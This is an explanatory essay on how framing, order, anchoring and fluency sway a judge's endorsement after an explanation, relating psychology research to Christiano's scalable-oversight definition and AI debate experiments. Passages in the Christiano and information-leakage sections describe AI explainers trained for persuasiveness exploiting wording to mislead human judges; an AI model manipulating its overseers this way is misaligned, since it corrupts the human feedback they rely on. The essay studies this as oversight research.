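# How Framing, Order and Presentation Affect Endorsement After an Explanation

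## Endorsement after explanation, and four ways presentation can sway it

Endorsement after explanation is a person's judgment that an action or claim is right, made after hearing an explanation of it. A patient gives it when agreeing to an operation that a surgeon has just described, and a juror gives it after the closing speeches. AI safety researchers are particularly interested in it because developers train AI systems partly on human ratings of what the systems do, and the systems increasingly do things that no human rater can assess unaided. Someone who can't judge an action directly might still be able to judge it after a good explanation. One proposal even defines a good action as one that a person would endorse in this way. But people's verdicts also shift with the wording of an explanation, the order of its parts, the numbers it opens with and how easy it is to read, even when the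 facts and reasons stay the same.

### Judging an action that no rater can check

Suppose a human rater has to score a program written by an AI model, but can't tell from reading the code whether it will run. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses this example to introduce scalable oversight, the problem of correctly rewarding an AI system for good behaviour when humans cannot efficiently judge that behaviour. The model is trained on these scores. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many ratings, but if the raters share a bias, the model learns to produce whatever that bias favours.

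People can test a program by running it, but other tasks offer no such check. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically wrong. One of their examples is judging from a batch of honesty tests how an advanced AI would behave in a situation where it could do serious harm, since nobody can safely put it in that situation to find out. They argue that human approval does not indicate correctness on such tasks. Expertise doesn't guarantee correct judgment either. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

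### Christiano's definition

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI on human feedback, considered a way round the problem in *Human arguments and AI control*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. He defined an action as good to the extent that he would judge it good after hearing a detailed explanation of its advantages, disadvantages and alternatives. He also gave a second definition, in which the judgement comes after a long and idealised process of reflection.

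Christiano thought the second definition useful as a concept and the first "a lot more actionable". With endorsement after explanation, the judge, meaning whoever hears the explanation and gives the verdict, can listen and then give a score that can be used to train a system. Nobody can carry out an idealised reflection, so its verdicts can't be collected for training. Christiano had also described a scheme between the two, in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, in which an AI agent estimates how highly a person would rate each possible action "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The agent has to predict a verdict that the person may never reach.

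Christiano assumed that AI systems would write the explanations, and that training would select them for being as compelling as possible, with no weight on honesty or on a wish to help. The judge must then be able to tell good actions from bad ones using only these explanations, which is a demanding condition. He thought the explanations would need to be very rich. They may depend on unfamiliar concepts that themselves need explaining, and they must cover the alternatives to an action and the evidence against it as well as the case for it. Different parts of an explanation could have different authors and serve different goals. He left open whether any of this is feasible even in principle, because a system may reach conclusions that it cannot convincingly justify to someone else. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* raises the same worry, noting that humans will often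 be unable to judge whether a superhuman system's justification is valid, let alone whether its behaviour is desirable.

Christiano proposed a test that uses only people. It pairs a few experts with a judge who knows almost nothing about their field, such as finance professionals with a consumer choosing financial products, or physicists with an undergraduate predicting the result of a new experiment. The experts care about neither the judge nor the truth. The judge has little time, the subject demands background knowledge and difficult reasoning, and the judge controls only what the experts are rewarded for. In the simplest arrangement, one expert makes a recommendation, a second argues against it, and the judge rewards whichever was more persuasive. The experimenters then compare the judge's answer with the answer the experts would have given, or with the truth if it is known. Christiano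 imagined trials of two to eight hours. Success would suggest that explanation can define the right action without much loss, at least for AI systems that resemble the human experts. He saw reasons to doubt that resemblance, because human experts may be too polite or too bad at deception to stand in for an AI, and an AI's thinking may be much stranger to the judge than a physicist's.

Researchers have since run experiments close to this one. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work at OpenAI in 2019 on ways for non-experts to get correct answers from experts. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people who had access to a text argued about it before judges who could not see it. Judges reached the right answer 84% of the time when two people argued opposite sides, and 74% of the time when they heard only one. A lone advocate for the wrong answer deceived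 them 40% of the time. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had AI models argue over little-known scientific developments. Lay judges were correct 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% after it, but hearing a single AI advocate did not improve their accuracy.

These results are mildly encouraging for Christiano's idea, but they measure how often judges reach an answer the researchers already know. A method can raise that rate while many individual verdicts still depend on how the case is presented. Carro and colleagues evidently designed their debates with this in mind. They had both sides write at the same time and reran each debate with the sides' positions swapped, partly because earlier work had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second. The UK AISI agenda lists the effect of small input changes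 on human judges as a question on which the institute knows of no prior work.

### Four effects of presentation

An explanation's content is the facts, options and reasons it conveys. Its presentation is everything that can vary while the content stays fixed, such as wording, order, opening numbers, style and medium. Psychologists have documented many ways in which presentation changes people's verdicts, and four of them matter most for endorsement after explanation.

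A framing effect is a change of verdict caused by describing the same options in different terms. Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981) gives an example from the economist Richard Thaler. Some shops charge card users more than cash customers to cover the cost of card payments. The credit-card industry asked people to call the difference a cash discount, not a credit-card surcharge. The prices are the same either way, but shoppers are less willing to accept a surcharge than to forgo a discount.

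An order effect occurs when the order in which someone hears the same cases or arguments changes their verdict. A hiring panel shows an order effect if it would pick one candidate after interviewing five people in alphabetical order and a different one after interviewing them in reverse. The effect can favour what comes first (primacy) or last (recency). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes both among the biases that could distort people's ratings of AI outputs.

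Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to move toward a number seen earlier. A house buyer who has seen a high asking price may value the house more highly than one who has seen a low one. An asking price carries some information, but anchoring also occurs with numbers that carry none. *Anchoring and Adjustment* describes an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at a number, then asked them what percentage of United Nations members are African countries. The median estimate was 45% among those who saw the wheel stop at 65, and 25% among those who saw it stop at 10.

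Fluency is the ease with which someone takes something in, and people may mistake that ease for a sign that a claim is true or that they have understood it. A reader might trust a safety notice in crisp type more than a smudged photocopy of the same notice. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) gives a parallel from eyesight. People use an object's sharpness to judge its distance, so they overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them in clear air. Sharpness is still often a good clue, and fluency may be too, since people who understand a subject often explain it more clearly.

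### The disease problem

In the best-known framing experiment, from the 1981 paper, Tversky and Kahneman gave short questionnaires to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. The students had to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak of an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs for fighting it. They were to treat the stated consequences as exact scientific estimates. One group read descriptions of the programs in terms of lives saved, and a second group read the same story with the consequences given as deaths.

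| Wording | Certain program | Risky program |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | A: 200 people will be saved. Chosen by 72% | B: a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. Chosen by 28% |
| Deaths (155 people) | C: 400 people will die. Chosen by 22% | D: a 1/3 chance that nobody will die and a 2/3 chance that 600 will die. Chosen by 78% |

Saving 200 out of 600 people means that 400 die, so A and C are the same program. B and D are also the same. The certain and risky programs have equal expected results, because a one-in-three chance of saving 600 people saves 200 on average. Yet a large majority chose the certain program when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and only a small minority chose it when they were described as deaths. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal in several groups, including university faculty and physicians.

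No student answered both versions, so the figures do not directly show anyone contradicting themselves. But if the two groups were alike apart from the wording they saw, the 50-point gap between 72% and 22% implies that at least half of such people would reverse their verdict on the same content, choosing the certain program under one description and rejecting it under the other.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the pattern with prospect theory, their model of how people value risky options. In the model, people value an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and each further gain or loss counts for a little less than the one before. The wording sets the reference point, which determines which program looks better. When outcomes are described as lives saved, saving 200 people feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so saving 200 for certain looks better than a one-in-three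 chance of saving 600. When they are described as deaths, 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, so a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths looks less terrible than 400 deaths for certain. The full model also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which underweight moderate and high probabilities.

Someone defending Christiano's definition could fairly reply that two lines on a questionnaire fall far short of a detailed explanation of advantages, disadvantages and alternatives. A proper explanation would mention that saving 200 people means losing 400, and the judge could then weigh both descriptions. Sometimes that is enough. In another of the 1981 problems, 73% of people made a pair of choices about gambles that left them worse off than a different pair on offer. When a second group saw the two pairs added up side by side, all 86 people chose the better one. The disease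 problem is harder to resolve. Tversky and Kahneman compared it to seeing two mountains whose relative heights appear to change as the viewer moves. The viewer knows that at least one impression must be wrong, and measuring the mountains could show which. There may be no correct ranking of the two disease programs to check against. According to the paper, people want their preferences not to depend on the wording, but when they discover that their preferences do, they are often unsure which one to give up.

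A fuller explanation would also have its own presentation, because whoever wrote it would still have to put the lives or the deaths first and choose the words for each. Some philosophers might conclude that such questions have no unique right answer, though that would take much more argument. But Christiano's definition depends on there being something a judge would say after hearing the explanation. If the judge would endorse an action after one presentation of the same content and not after another, it is unclear which action the definition picks out as good.

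## When two explanations have the same content

Calling a change in verdict a fault assumes that nothing relevant changed between the two explanations. If the second explanation gives the judge new information, a different verdict may be reasonable. Researchers dispute the assumption even in the disease problem, where it looks safe because saving 200 of 600 people means losing 400.

"Same content" could mean at least four things, listed here from the easiest to check to the hardest.

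| Standard | Two explanations have the same content if | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | they consist of the same sentences, in any order | whatever the order suggests, such as which event caused which |
| Logical equivalence | each must be true whenever the other is | wording, and whatever a choice of words implies |
| Information equivalence | a listener also learns nothing relevant from the speaker's choice of one over the other | which features the listener thinks about |
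| Same reasons | they also bring the same reasons to the listener's attention | anything that bears on no reason, such as the colour of the paper |

These standards don't form a strict ladder. Two explanations can share every sentence and still convey different information.

### The same sentences in another order

A reader who sees "The patient took the new drug. Her heartbeat became irregular" will suspect the drug. If the sentences are swapped, the drug looks like the treatment. Both sentences are true in either order, but the reader has good reason to think worse of the drug after the first version, unless the writer says when each event happened. Order can also carry information in longer explanations, since readers may reasonably expect the most important argument to come first.

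Swapping two words in a sentence can have a similar effect. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, gave 597 American adults a short report on a study that had found girls and boys equally good at mathematics. Some read that girls did as well as boys, and others read that boys did as well as girls. The participants then had to choose which gender was naturally more skilled. Most later said that these sentences had influenced their choice. Of these participants, 51% chose boys after reading that girls did as well as boys, compared with 29% after reading the reverse. Among the others the gap was much wider, at 77% compared with 35%.

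Holmes and colleagues favour the explanation that "girls are as good as boys" treats boys as the standard to reach. People who were better at spotting this implication on a separate test were also more likely to choose whichever group the report had used as the standard. The implication is a real feature of how people talk, but it is at most a clue to what the writer believes, and the report's evidence was that the two groups performed equally well.

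### "200 saved" read as "at least 200 saved"

Whether two sentences are logically equivalent depends on what readers take them to mean. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, points out that people often use a number to mean a minimum. Someone with twelve dollars can truthfully answer "yes" when asked if they have ten. If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, and "400 people will die" means at least 400, then the two descriptions of the certain program are not equivalent, because the first allows for more survivors and the second for more deaths. A reader could then consistently choose the certain program under the first description and the gamble under the second.

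Mandel tested this with a version of the problem about 600 people in a war-torn region. Asked afterwards, 64% of participants said they had read the number in the certain option as "at least", 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". The framing effect appeared only in the first group. The standard wording may encourage the "at least" reading, because it gives both possible outcomes of the gamble but only half the outcome of the certain option, as Kühberger notes in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*. When Mandel filled in the missing half ("200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved"), only 24% answered "at least", and the framing no longer affected participants' choices.

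Larger studies suggest that this explains only part of the effect. In another of Mandel's experiments, 58% of people chose the certain option when the wording was about lives saved, and 26% did when it was about deaths. With the word "exactly" added, the figures were 59% and 43%, but with about 38 people in each group, the narrowing was not statistically significant. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the experiment with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly" included. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, presented similar problems to 1,697 American adults. With the standard wording, people took the gamble 23.8% of the time when the outcomes were gains and 47.5% when they were losses. With every outcome spelled out, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%.

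Full descriptions removed more than half of the gap, leaving about ten points. Even full descriptions involve a choice of words. DeKay found that the remaining gap could be explained by a model in which "400 people will not be saved" counts as much less bad than "400 people will die".

### What calling a glass half full implies

A half-full glass is also half empty, but speakers don't choose between the two phrases at random. In an experiment by Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson, people described a four-ounce cup with water up to the two-ounce line. According to Joyful Public Speaking's blog post *Is the glass half full or half empty?* (2018), 88% called the cup half full if it had previously been empty, compared with 31% if it had previously been full.

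A listener can work backwards from this. Suppose that 100 cups started empty and 100 started full. At those rates, speakers will call 88 of the first hundred half full and 12 half empty, and 31 of the second hundred half full and 69 half empty. Of the 81 cups that they call half empty, 69 started full, which is 85%. Of the 119 that they call half full, 88 started empty, which is 74%. Each phrase is therefore evidence about the cup's history, and "half empty" is the stronger evidence of the two. The general rule, as Sher and McKenzie put it in *Framing effects and rationality*, covers a speaker choosing between two descriptions, A and B. If speakers are more likely to choose A when some condition C holds than when it doesn't, then C is more probable after a listener hears A than after hearing B:

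If P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C), then P(C | "A") > P(C | "B").

Psychologists call this information leakage. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argued that a framing effect is irrational only if the two descriptions are information equivalent, meaning that a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from which one the speaker chose. Most researchers treat the leaked information as something the speaker implies. Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, uses the case to examine where philosophers should draw the line between what a sentence means and what a speaker implies by using it.

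Listeners pick up the leaked information, often without noticing. Sher and McKenzie gave people one full cup of water and one empty one, and asked them to pour half the water into the empty cup and then place either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked spot. People asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had started full than people asked for a half-full cup. Follow-up questionnaires showed that they did not know what the experiment was about.

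The same thing happens with descriptions that matter more. A doctor who gives a treatment's survival rate rather than its death rate implies that survival is higher than usual, so a patient who doesn't know the usual rate has some reason to think better of the treatment. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that separated this inference from the wording. One group rated a basketball player who had either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots, and rated him higher in the "made" version. A second group read the same descriptions and guessed how a typical player performs. Those who read "made" tended to guess lower. A third group read that the player had made 40% and missed 60%, along with a guess from someone in the second group. They rated him higher when the guess came from someone who had read "made",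 even though their own description was neutral, so the inference alone was enough to reproduce the effect. In a further experiment, the effect was much smaller among people who knew a lot about basketball and so had less need to guess.

This defence of framing effects depends on how the speaker chose the words. Wording usually carries some information in ordinary conversation, but in most experiments chance decides who reads which version, so the wording carries none, although the participants can't know that. In Christiano's proposal, training selects explainers for being persuasive. Such an explainer might quote the survival rate of every treatment it recommends, good or bad, and would mislead a judge who interpreted the wording as they would in ordinary conversation. People can adjust to some extent. Across six experiments with 1,211 participants, Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in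 *From preference shifts to information leaks*, found that framing effects consistently shrank, but did not vanish, when the speaker was competing with the listener.

Leakage has not yet explained the disease problem. Sher and McKenzie found that speakers' preferences affect how they describe the programs. When people who had read full descriptions of both programs had to describe them to a committee, 81% of those who preferred the certain program described its outcome in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But the standard problem describes both programs in the same terms, either lives saved or deaths. Someone would still have to show why describing both in terms of lives saved recommends the certain one, and McKenzie and colleagues say that no one has shown this.

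### The same facts with different reasons in view

Sometimes two descriptions are logically equivalent and imply nothing different about the speaker, but still lead a judge to opposite conclusions. In an example from Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the economist Thomas Schelling told his students that the tax code reduces a family's tax for each child, and asked whether the reduction should be larger for the rich than for the poor. They found the idea unacceptable. Schelling then pointed out that the code treats a childless family as the default, and that lawmakers could equally start from a family with two children and charge smaller families a surcharge. He asked whether the childless poor should pay as large a surcharge as the childless rich, and the students objected to that as well.

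No tax code can satisfy both of the students' answers. At any given income, the taxes on a childless family and a family with two children differ by some amount D. Under the first description, D is a reward for having children, and under the second it is a penalty for not having them. The students' first answer requires D to be no larger for the rich than for the poor, but their second requires it to be larger.

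Kahneman concluded that people's moral feelings about such questions depend on how the issue is described, and that people have no underlying view for the wording to distort. A more charitable reading is that each question drew attention to a real reason. Poor parents need more help with the cost of children, and poor people without children can less easily afford a surcharge. On that reading, neither answer was foolish, but the students had not yet weighed the two reasons against each other.

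Pictures raise a similar problem. Suppose one version of a report says that a flood reached the upper windows of a village school, and another includes a photograph of the flooded school. The photograph also shows how many houses stand nearby and whether anyone is on the roof, so part of the difference is information that a longer text could include. But a reader who already knew all of this might still respond differently on seeing the photograph. The philosopher David Velleman based an argument about informed choice on such differences.

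Experiments with children show that how a known fact is presented can matter a great deal. In *Rational framing effects*, José Luis Bermúdez (2022) reviews several in which a child could have one treat immediately or two after a wait. Children with the treats in front of them were much worse at waiting than children who saw only a picture of them. In a related study, children told to think of marshmallows as "white, puffy clouds" and pretzels as little brown logs waited 13 minutes on average, while those told to think about how chewy or salty the treats were waited five. All of the children knew what was on offer, but they were thinking about different features of it.

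### Bermúdez's case for rational framing

Bermúdez, a philosopher, thinks that people can sometimes be right to value one outcome differently under two descriptions. Most decision theorists hold that they never can, a principle known as extensionality. His main example comes from Aeschylus's play *Agamemnon*. The Greek fleet can't sail for Troy until Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. He prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. But he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

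Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. Someone with truly cyclical preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, can never settle, because they always like another option better. Bermúdez argues that Agamemnon's preferences don't form a closed loop, because people choose between outcomes under descriptions, and he ranks the sacrifice highest under one description and lowest under the other.

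Bermúdez argues that valuing the same thing differently under different descriptions can be rational. People have reasons for their preferences, and some reasons are visible only under a particular description. Describing Agamemnon's sacrifice of his daughter as obedience to a goddess draws attention to his duty to the fleet and almost hides his duty as a father. Someone deciding a complicated question should consider all the relevant reasons, and so should look at it under more than one description. If their valuations then differ, the difference comes from deliberating properly, and Bermúdez thinks it is rational because the process that produced it was rational.

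He also applies the idea to everyday cases, such as two drivers stuck in a snowdrift. One driver would most like to stay in the warm car while the other digs, and his second choice is that they both dig. This driver then asks why he prefers both digging to digging alone, and realises that it is partly because sharing the work is fair. When he thinks as "we", about what the two of them should do together, he ranks both digging first because it is fair, though he still ranks it below staying in the car when he thinks as "I".

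Bermúdez defends framing effects as rational only when people know that they are looking at one outcome under two descriptions. He does not defend the usual answers to the disease problem, where he thinks people typically fail to see that the options are equivalent and back-pedal when someone points it out.

One objection is that if Agamemnon knows there is only one act, he still has to decide whether to do it. He can't obey Artemis without killing Iphigenia, and his two preferences together don't tell him what to do. A traditional decision theorist could similarly say that the driver has noticed a reason he had overlooked and should now rank the outcomes once, with fairness included. Bermúdez answers that some conflicts have too many sides for any single description to capture. That may be true of Agamemnon's conflict, but it seems less convincing when the driver is only deciding whether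 to pick up a shovel.

McKenzie and colleagues offer a different account of hard conflicts. They think a rational person's values may not rank two options, as with Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who was torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying with his mother. Vague values can have the same result. Suppose someone cares about one quality of a product between two and three times as much as another. A product scoring 5 on both qualities then beats one scoring 4 and 6, because the lost point on the first quality matters more than the extra point on the second. But their values don't determine whether it beats one scoring 4 and 7.5, because the lost point could be worth anything from 2 to 3 points on the second quality, and the gain is 2.5. If the wording tips the choice in such a case, neither choice is a mistake, so someone can reverse their choice without error and without valuing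 one thing in two ways. However, McKenzie and colleagues admit that the theory of rational choice under unresolved conflict is "hardly settled".

Neither account places much importance on who chooses the descriptions. Agamemnon switches between his two descriptions without help, but someone listening to an explanation mostly gets the descriptions its author supplies. Seeing more reasons improves the listener's decision only if the author hasn't left out the description that would have changed it.

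### Irrelevant, informative and reason-revealing differences

A difference between two explanations is irrelevant if it gives the judge no evidence and no reason. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune is a clear example, because a random number has no bearing on how many African countries belong to the United Nations. A difference is informative if the judge can learn something from it about the facts or the speaker, as with "half empty" from an ordinary speaker. It is reason-revealing if it draws attention to a consideration that the other explanation left in the background, as Schelling's second question arguably did.

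A shift in verdict is plainly an error only when the difference between the explanations is irrelevant, and even then it depends on the kind of verdict. A person whose values don't rank two options does nothing wrong by letting the colour of the paper decide between them. But endorsing an action means judging that it is right. If a judge calls an action right when the explanation is printed on white paper and wrong when it is printed on yellow, at least one of those judgments is false, or the judge called the action right when there was no fact about whether it was.

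A judge who ignores an informative difference may be making a mistake, though responding to it doesn't guarantee reaching the truth, as the mathematics report shows. When a difference reveals a reason, changing one's mind can be a sign of good thinking, but the judge still has to decide how much the new reason counts. Content includes reasons as well as facts, so both kinds of difference are differences in content, not just in presentation. A fair test of whether presentation alone sways a judge would have to remove them first, for instance by telling the judge the usual survival rate or showing both of Schelling's questions together.

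People can disagree about which class a difference belongs to, and the disagreement may be about values. In the 1980s the British government introduced a local tax that it called the community charge and opponents called a poll tax. Bermúdez observes that "charge" suggested a price for services, which it seems fair to make the same for everyone, while "poll tax" highlighted how unequal the burden was. Someone who thinks taxes should depend on income will say that "poll tax" revealed a reason to oppose the tax, while someone who thinks equal access to services justifies an equal price may call the name a smear. They can agree on who pays what and still disagree about whether a voter who changed sides on hearing the other name had learned something or been swayed by a label.

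Kahneman and Tversky eventually concluded that, as Kahneman wrote in 2000, "it is the decision maker who should determine" whether two versions of a problem differ enough to justify different choices. This avoids having a psychologist impose an answer, but people don't all give the same one. In two experiments by Deborah Frisch that McKenzie and colleagues cite, 69% and 47% of the people who had shown a framing effect on the disease problem said afterwards that the two versions should be treated alike. Under Kahneman's rule, someone judging explanations must also decide whether two of them differ in any way that matters, and the wording of that question could affect the answer too.

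## What a stable endorsement is and how to measure it

If we count informative and reason-revealing differences between two explanations as content, every other difference is presentation. We can then write a verdict as a function V(j, c, p) of the judge j, the content c and the presentation p. Suppose Ana agrees to an operation after reading that 90% of patients survive it, but would have refused if she had read that 10% die. Both versions also give the usual survival rate for such operations, so she learns nothing extra from the wording. Her case is a reversal because, for the same judge and content, V is "yes" under one presentation and "no" under the other.

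An endorsement is stable over a set of presentations P if the judge would give it under every one of them:

V(j, c, p) = "yes" for every p in P.

The same definition works for a refusal or a choice. For ratings it needs a tolerance, such as five points on a 100-point scale.

Anyone who calls an endorsement stable has to state the set P of versions it is stable over, because no endorsement is stable over every possible version: P could include one in a language Ana can't read. Stability over a small set is also weak evidence of stability over a larger one. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, considers the worry that everyday judgments face several frames at once. Suppose an explanation has five features, such as its wording and its order, and each has an independent 20% chance of being one that would flip the verdict. The chance that at least one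 would is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Demaree-Cotton knew of no research on how frames combine, so nobody could say whether the independence assumption was realistic.

### Persistence, agreement, confidence and correctness

A judge's endorsement is stable if, on a given occasion, they would give the same verdict under different presentations, and persistent if they give the same verdict again later. A doctor who rejects an operation every year after reading a report that gives death rates is persistent, but might have approved it every time if the report had given survival rates. Someone can also hold a stable view of capital punishment at 20 and an equally stable opposite view at 40.

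Judges can each be fairly steady and still disagree with one another. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked 82 people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks, shuffling the layout each time. On one pair the choices split 63% to 37%, but people gave their own usual answer 86% of the time on average. Judges can also agree without being steady. For example, a committee could unanimously approve a plan under one wording and unanimously reject it under another.

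Confidence is a poor guide to stability because people usually see only one presentation. Someone who reads only about lives saved never sees the description that would have changed their mind, so they have no reason to feel unsure. Expertise may not make judgments much more stable either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that even high academic expertise did not appear to reduce framing or order effects in the moral scenarios they tested.

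A stable verdict can also be wrong. A judge who approves every action gives stable verdicts but is mistaken about every bad action. Goldin and Reck (2018) give a less extreme example in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*. Some people choose a smaller payment now over a larger one later, whichever option is the default. Their choice is stable, but if it only reflects impatience, it may not serve them best.

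Instability limits how accurate verdicts can be. If a yes-or-no question has a right answer, anyone who would reverse their verdict when the presentation changes is wrong under one of the two presentations. So if half of all judges would reverse, and each presentation is equally common, at least a quarter of all verdicts are wrong. Stability doesn't guarantee accuracy, however, because perfectly stable verdicts can all be wrong.

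### What a comparison of two groups can show

In a between-person experiment, each person sees only one wording. A share p of people choose some option under the first wording, and a share q choose it under the second. If people are assigned to wordings at random, p and q are good estimates of the shares of the whole population that would choose the option under each. But nobody answers both, so the researchers can't count how many people would change their answer with the wording.

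They can work out a range. Let x be the share who would choose the option under both wordings. Then p − x would choose it only under the first, and q − x only under the second. Adding these gives the share who would reverse:

R = p + q − 2x.

R is smallest when x is as large as possible. Since x can't exceed p or q, its largest value is the smaller of the two, which makes R equal to |p − q|. R is largest when x is as small as possible. The share who would choose the option under at least one wording is p + q − x, and this can't exceed 1, so x is at least p + q − 1. It also can't be negative. Therefore:

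|p − q| ≤ R ≤ p + q − 2·max(0, p + q − 1).

In the disease problem, 78% chose the risky program when the outcomes were deaths and 28% did when they were lives saved. The lower bound is 0.78 − 0.28 = 0.50. For the upper bound, p + q is 1.06, so x must be at least 0.06, and R can be at most 1.06 − 0.12 = 0.94. Two very different populations of 100 people would produce the same experimental result:

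| What people would choose | Fewest reversals | Most reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Risky program under both wordings | 28 | 6 |
| Risky program only when told of deaths | 50 | 72 |
| Risky program only when told of lives saved | 0 | 22 |
| Certain program under both wordings | 22 | 0 |
| Total who would reverse | 50 | 94 |

The lower bound is the true figure only if there are no frame-defiers, Goldin and Reck's term for people who move against the general trend. The right-hand column has 22 of them, who gamble when told of lives saved and choose the safe option when told of deaths. That many seems unlikely, but it is consistent with the two percentages.

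This matters for arguments about how far people can trust their moral judgments. Demaree-Cotton treats the difference between two groups as the chance that a random person would have judged differently under the other frame. She estimates that about 80% of people in a set of published experiments would have judged the same way under either frame, and suggests that this may be reliable enough. The most reassuring result in her review comes from an experiment in which people judged whether two acts that differed only in luck were morally equivalent. People said yes 62% of the time when the cases came in one order and 66% in the other. She infers that 96% would have given the same answer either way. But these results are compatible with anywhere from 4% to 72% of people changing their answer with the order, and the 96% estimate holds only if there were no frame-defiers.

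Even a difference of zero between two wordings doesn't establish that endorsements are stable. If half the people choose an option under each wording, anywhere from none to all of the people could reverse their choice when the wording changes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, conclude that between-person experiments alone can't accurately estimate the extent of moral framing effects.

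### Asking the same person twice

Researchers can test for stability with a within-person experiment, asking each person both versions of a question and counting the reversals. However, people may remember their first answer, or notice that the two questions are the same and try to be consistent.

LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, gave 292 Princeton undergraduates both versions of the disease problem, about 50 minutes apart, with other tasks in between. In their first answers, 25% of those who read about lives saved chose the risky program, compared with 57% of those who read about deaths. By the formula above, at least 32% should have reversed, but only 28% did. Sampling error could easily explain the four-point shortfall, but the direction of the reversals suggests another cause.

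Three-quarters of the reversals (21% of all participants) followed the wording in the usual direction, and the rest (7%) went against it. Across both answers, the gap between the wordings was therefore 21 − 7 = 14 points. For first answers alone, it was 32 points. Since half the participants saw each version first, the gaps for first and second answers must average 14, so the gap for second answers was about −4. The wording of the second version had almost no effect, presumably because many people stuck to their first answer.

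People who scored high on a questionnaire about enjoying effortful thought were more consistent than the rest (79% compared with 65%). But the wording affected their first answers as much as it affected everyone else's. LeBoeuf and Shafir conclude that these people were better at avoiding inconsistency but no better at resisting a frame. A consistency score can therefore make a judge look more stable than they are.

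Researchers try to hide the connection between the two versions, usually with filler questions and time delays (Aczel, Szollosi and Bago, *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs*). They can also bury the matching questions among many others. In *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm* (Wyszynski and Diederich, 2023), each student made hundreds of choices, each within one to three seconds, while the disease, the number of people affected and the odds varied. This makes individual answers hard to remember, but choices made that quickly are weak evidence of what people would conclude after a detailed explanation.

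Showing both versions side by side removes the need for disguise, but it may measure something else. In three of the six studies in *Moral preference reversals*, people rated directly killing one person to save many as worse than indirectly killing one person to save a few when they considered the cases separately, but reversed that ranking when they considered them together. These were two different cases, not two presentations of one, but the results suggest that comparing things is a different task from judging them singly. A side-by-side comparison can't show what a judge would have said after hearing only one explanation.

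A study can combine both designs by showing each person both versions in random order. The first answers then put bounds on how many endorsements are stable, and memory of an earlier answer can't distort those bounds. The pairs of answers give a direct count to compare with the bounds.

### How often people change their answer to an identical question

LeBoeuf and Shafir's students also voted for one of two political candidates. The two versions offered the same policies but changed which candidate represented the status quo, which LeBoeuf and Shafir admit is more than a change of description. Students' first votes differed by only 16 points between versions, yet 38% of students reversed their vote between versions, and 43% of those reversals went in the unexpected direction. Some of these students may have been frame-defiers, but others may just have been undecided and might have changed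 their vote even if they had read the same version twice.

Researchers have to repeat an identical question to find out how many people do that. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, and asked them to rate on a seven-point scale whether someone should do it. Six to eight days later, the participants rated the same dilemmas again, with only the characters' names changed. On average, 49% of ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint between "should" and "should not" (8% to 20%, depending on the dilemma). A further 11% moved onto or off the midpoint, which was labelled "neither".

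Second thoughts seem to explain only a small part of this. When 241 of the participants came back for a third round, those who had already crossed the midpoint were more likely to cross it again, which would be surprising if they had found a good reason to change their minds. People who said they had changed their minds after thinking about or discussing the dilemmas accounted for only about a fifth of the crossings.

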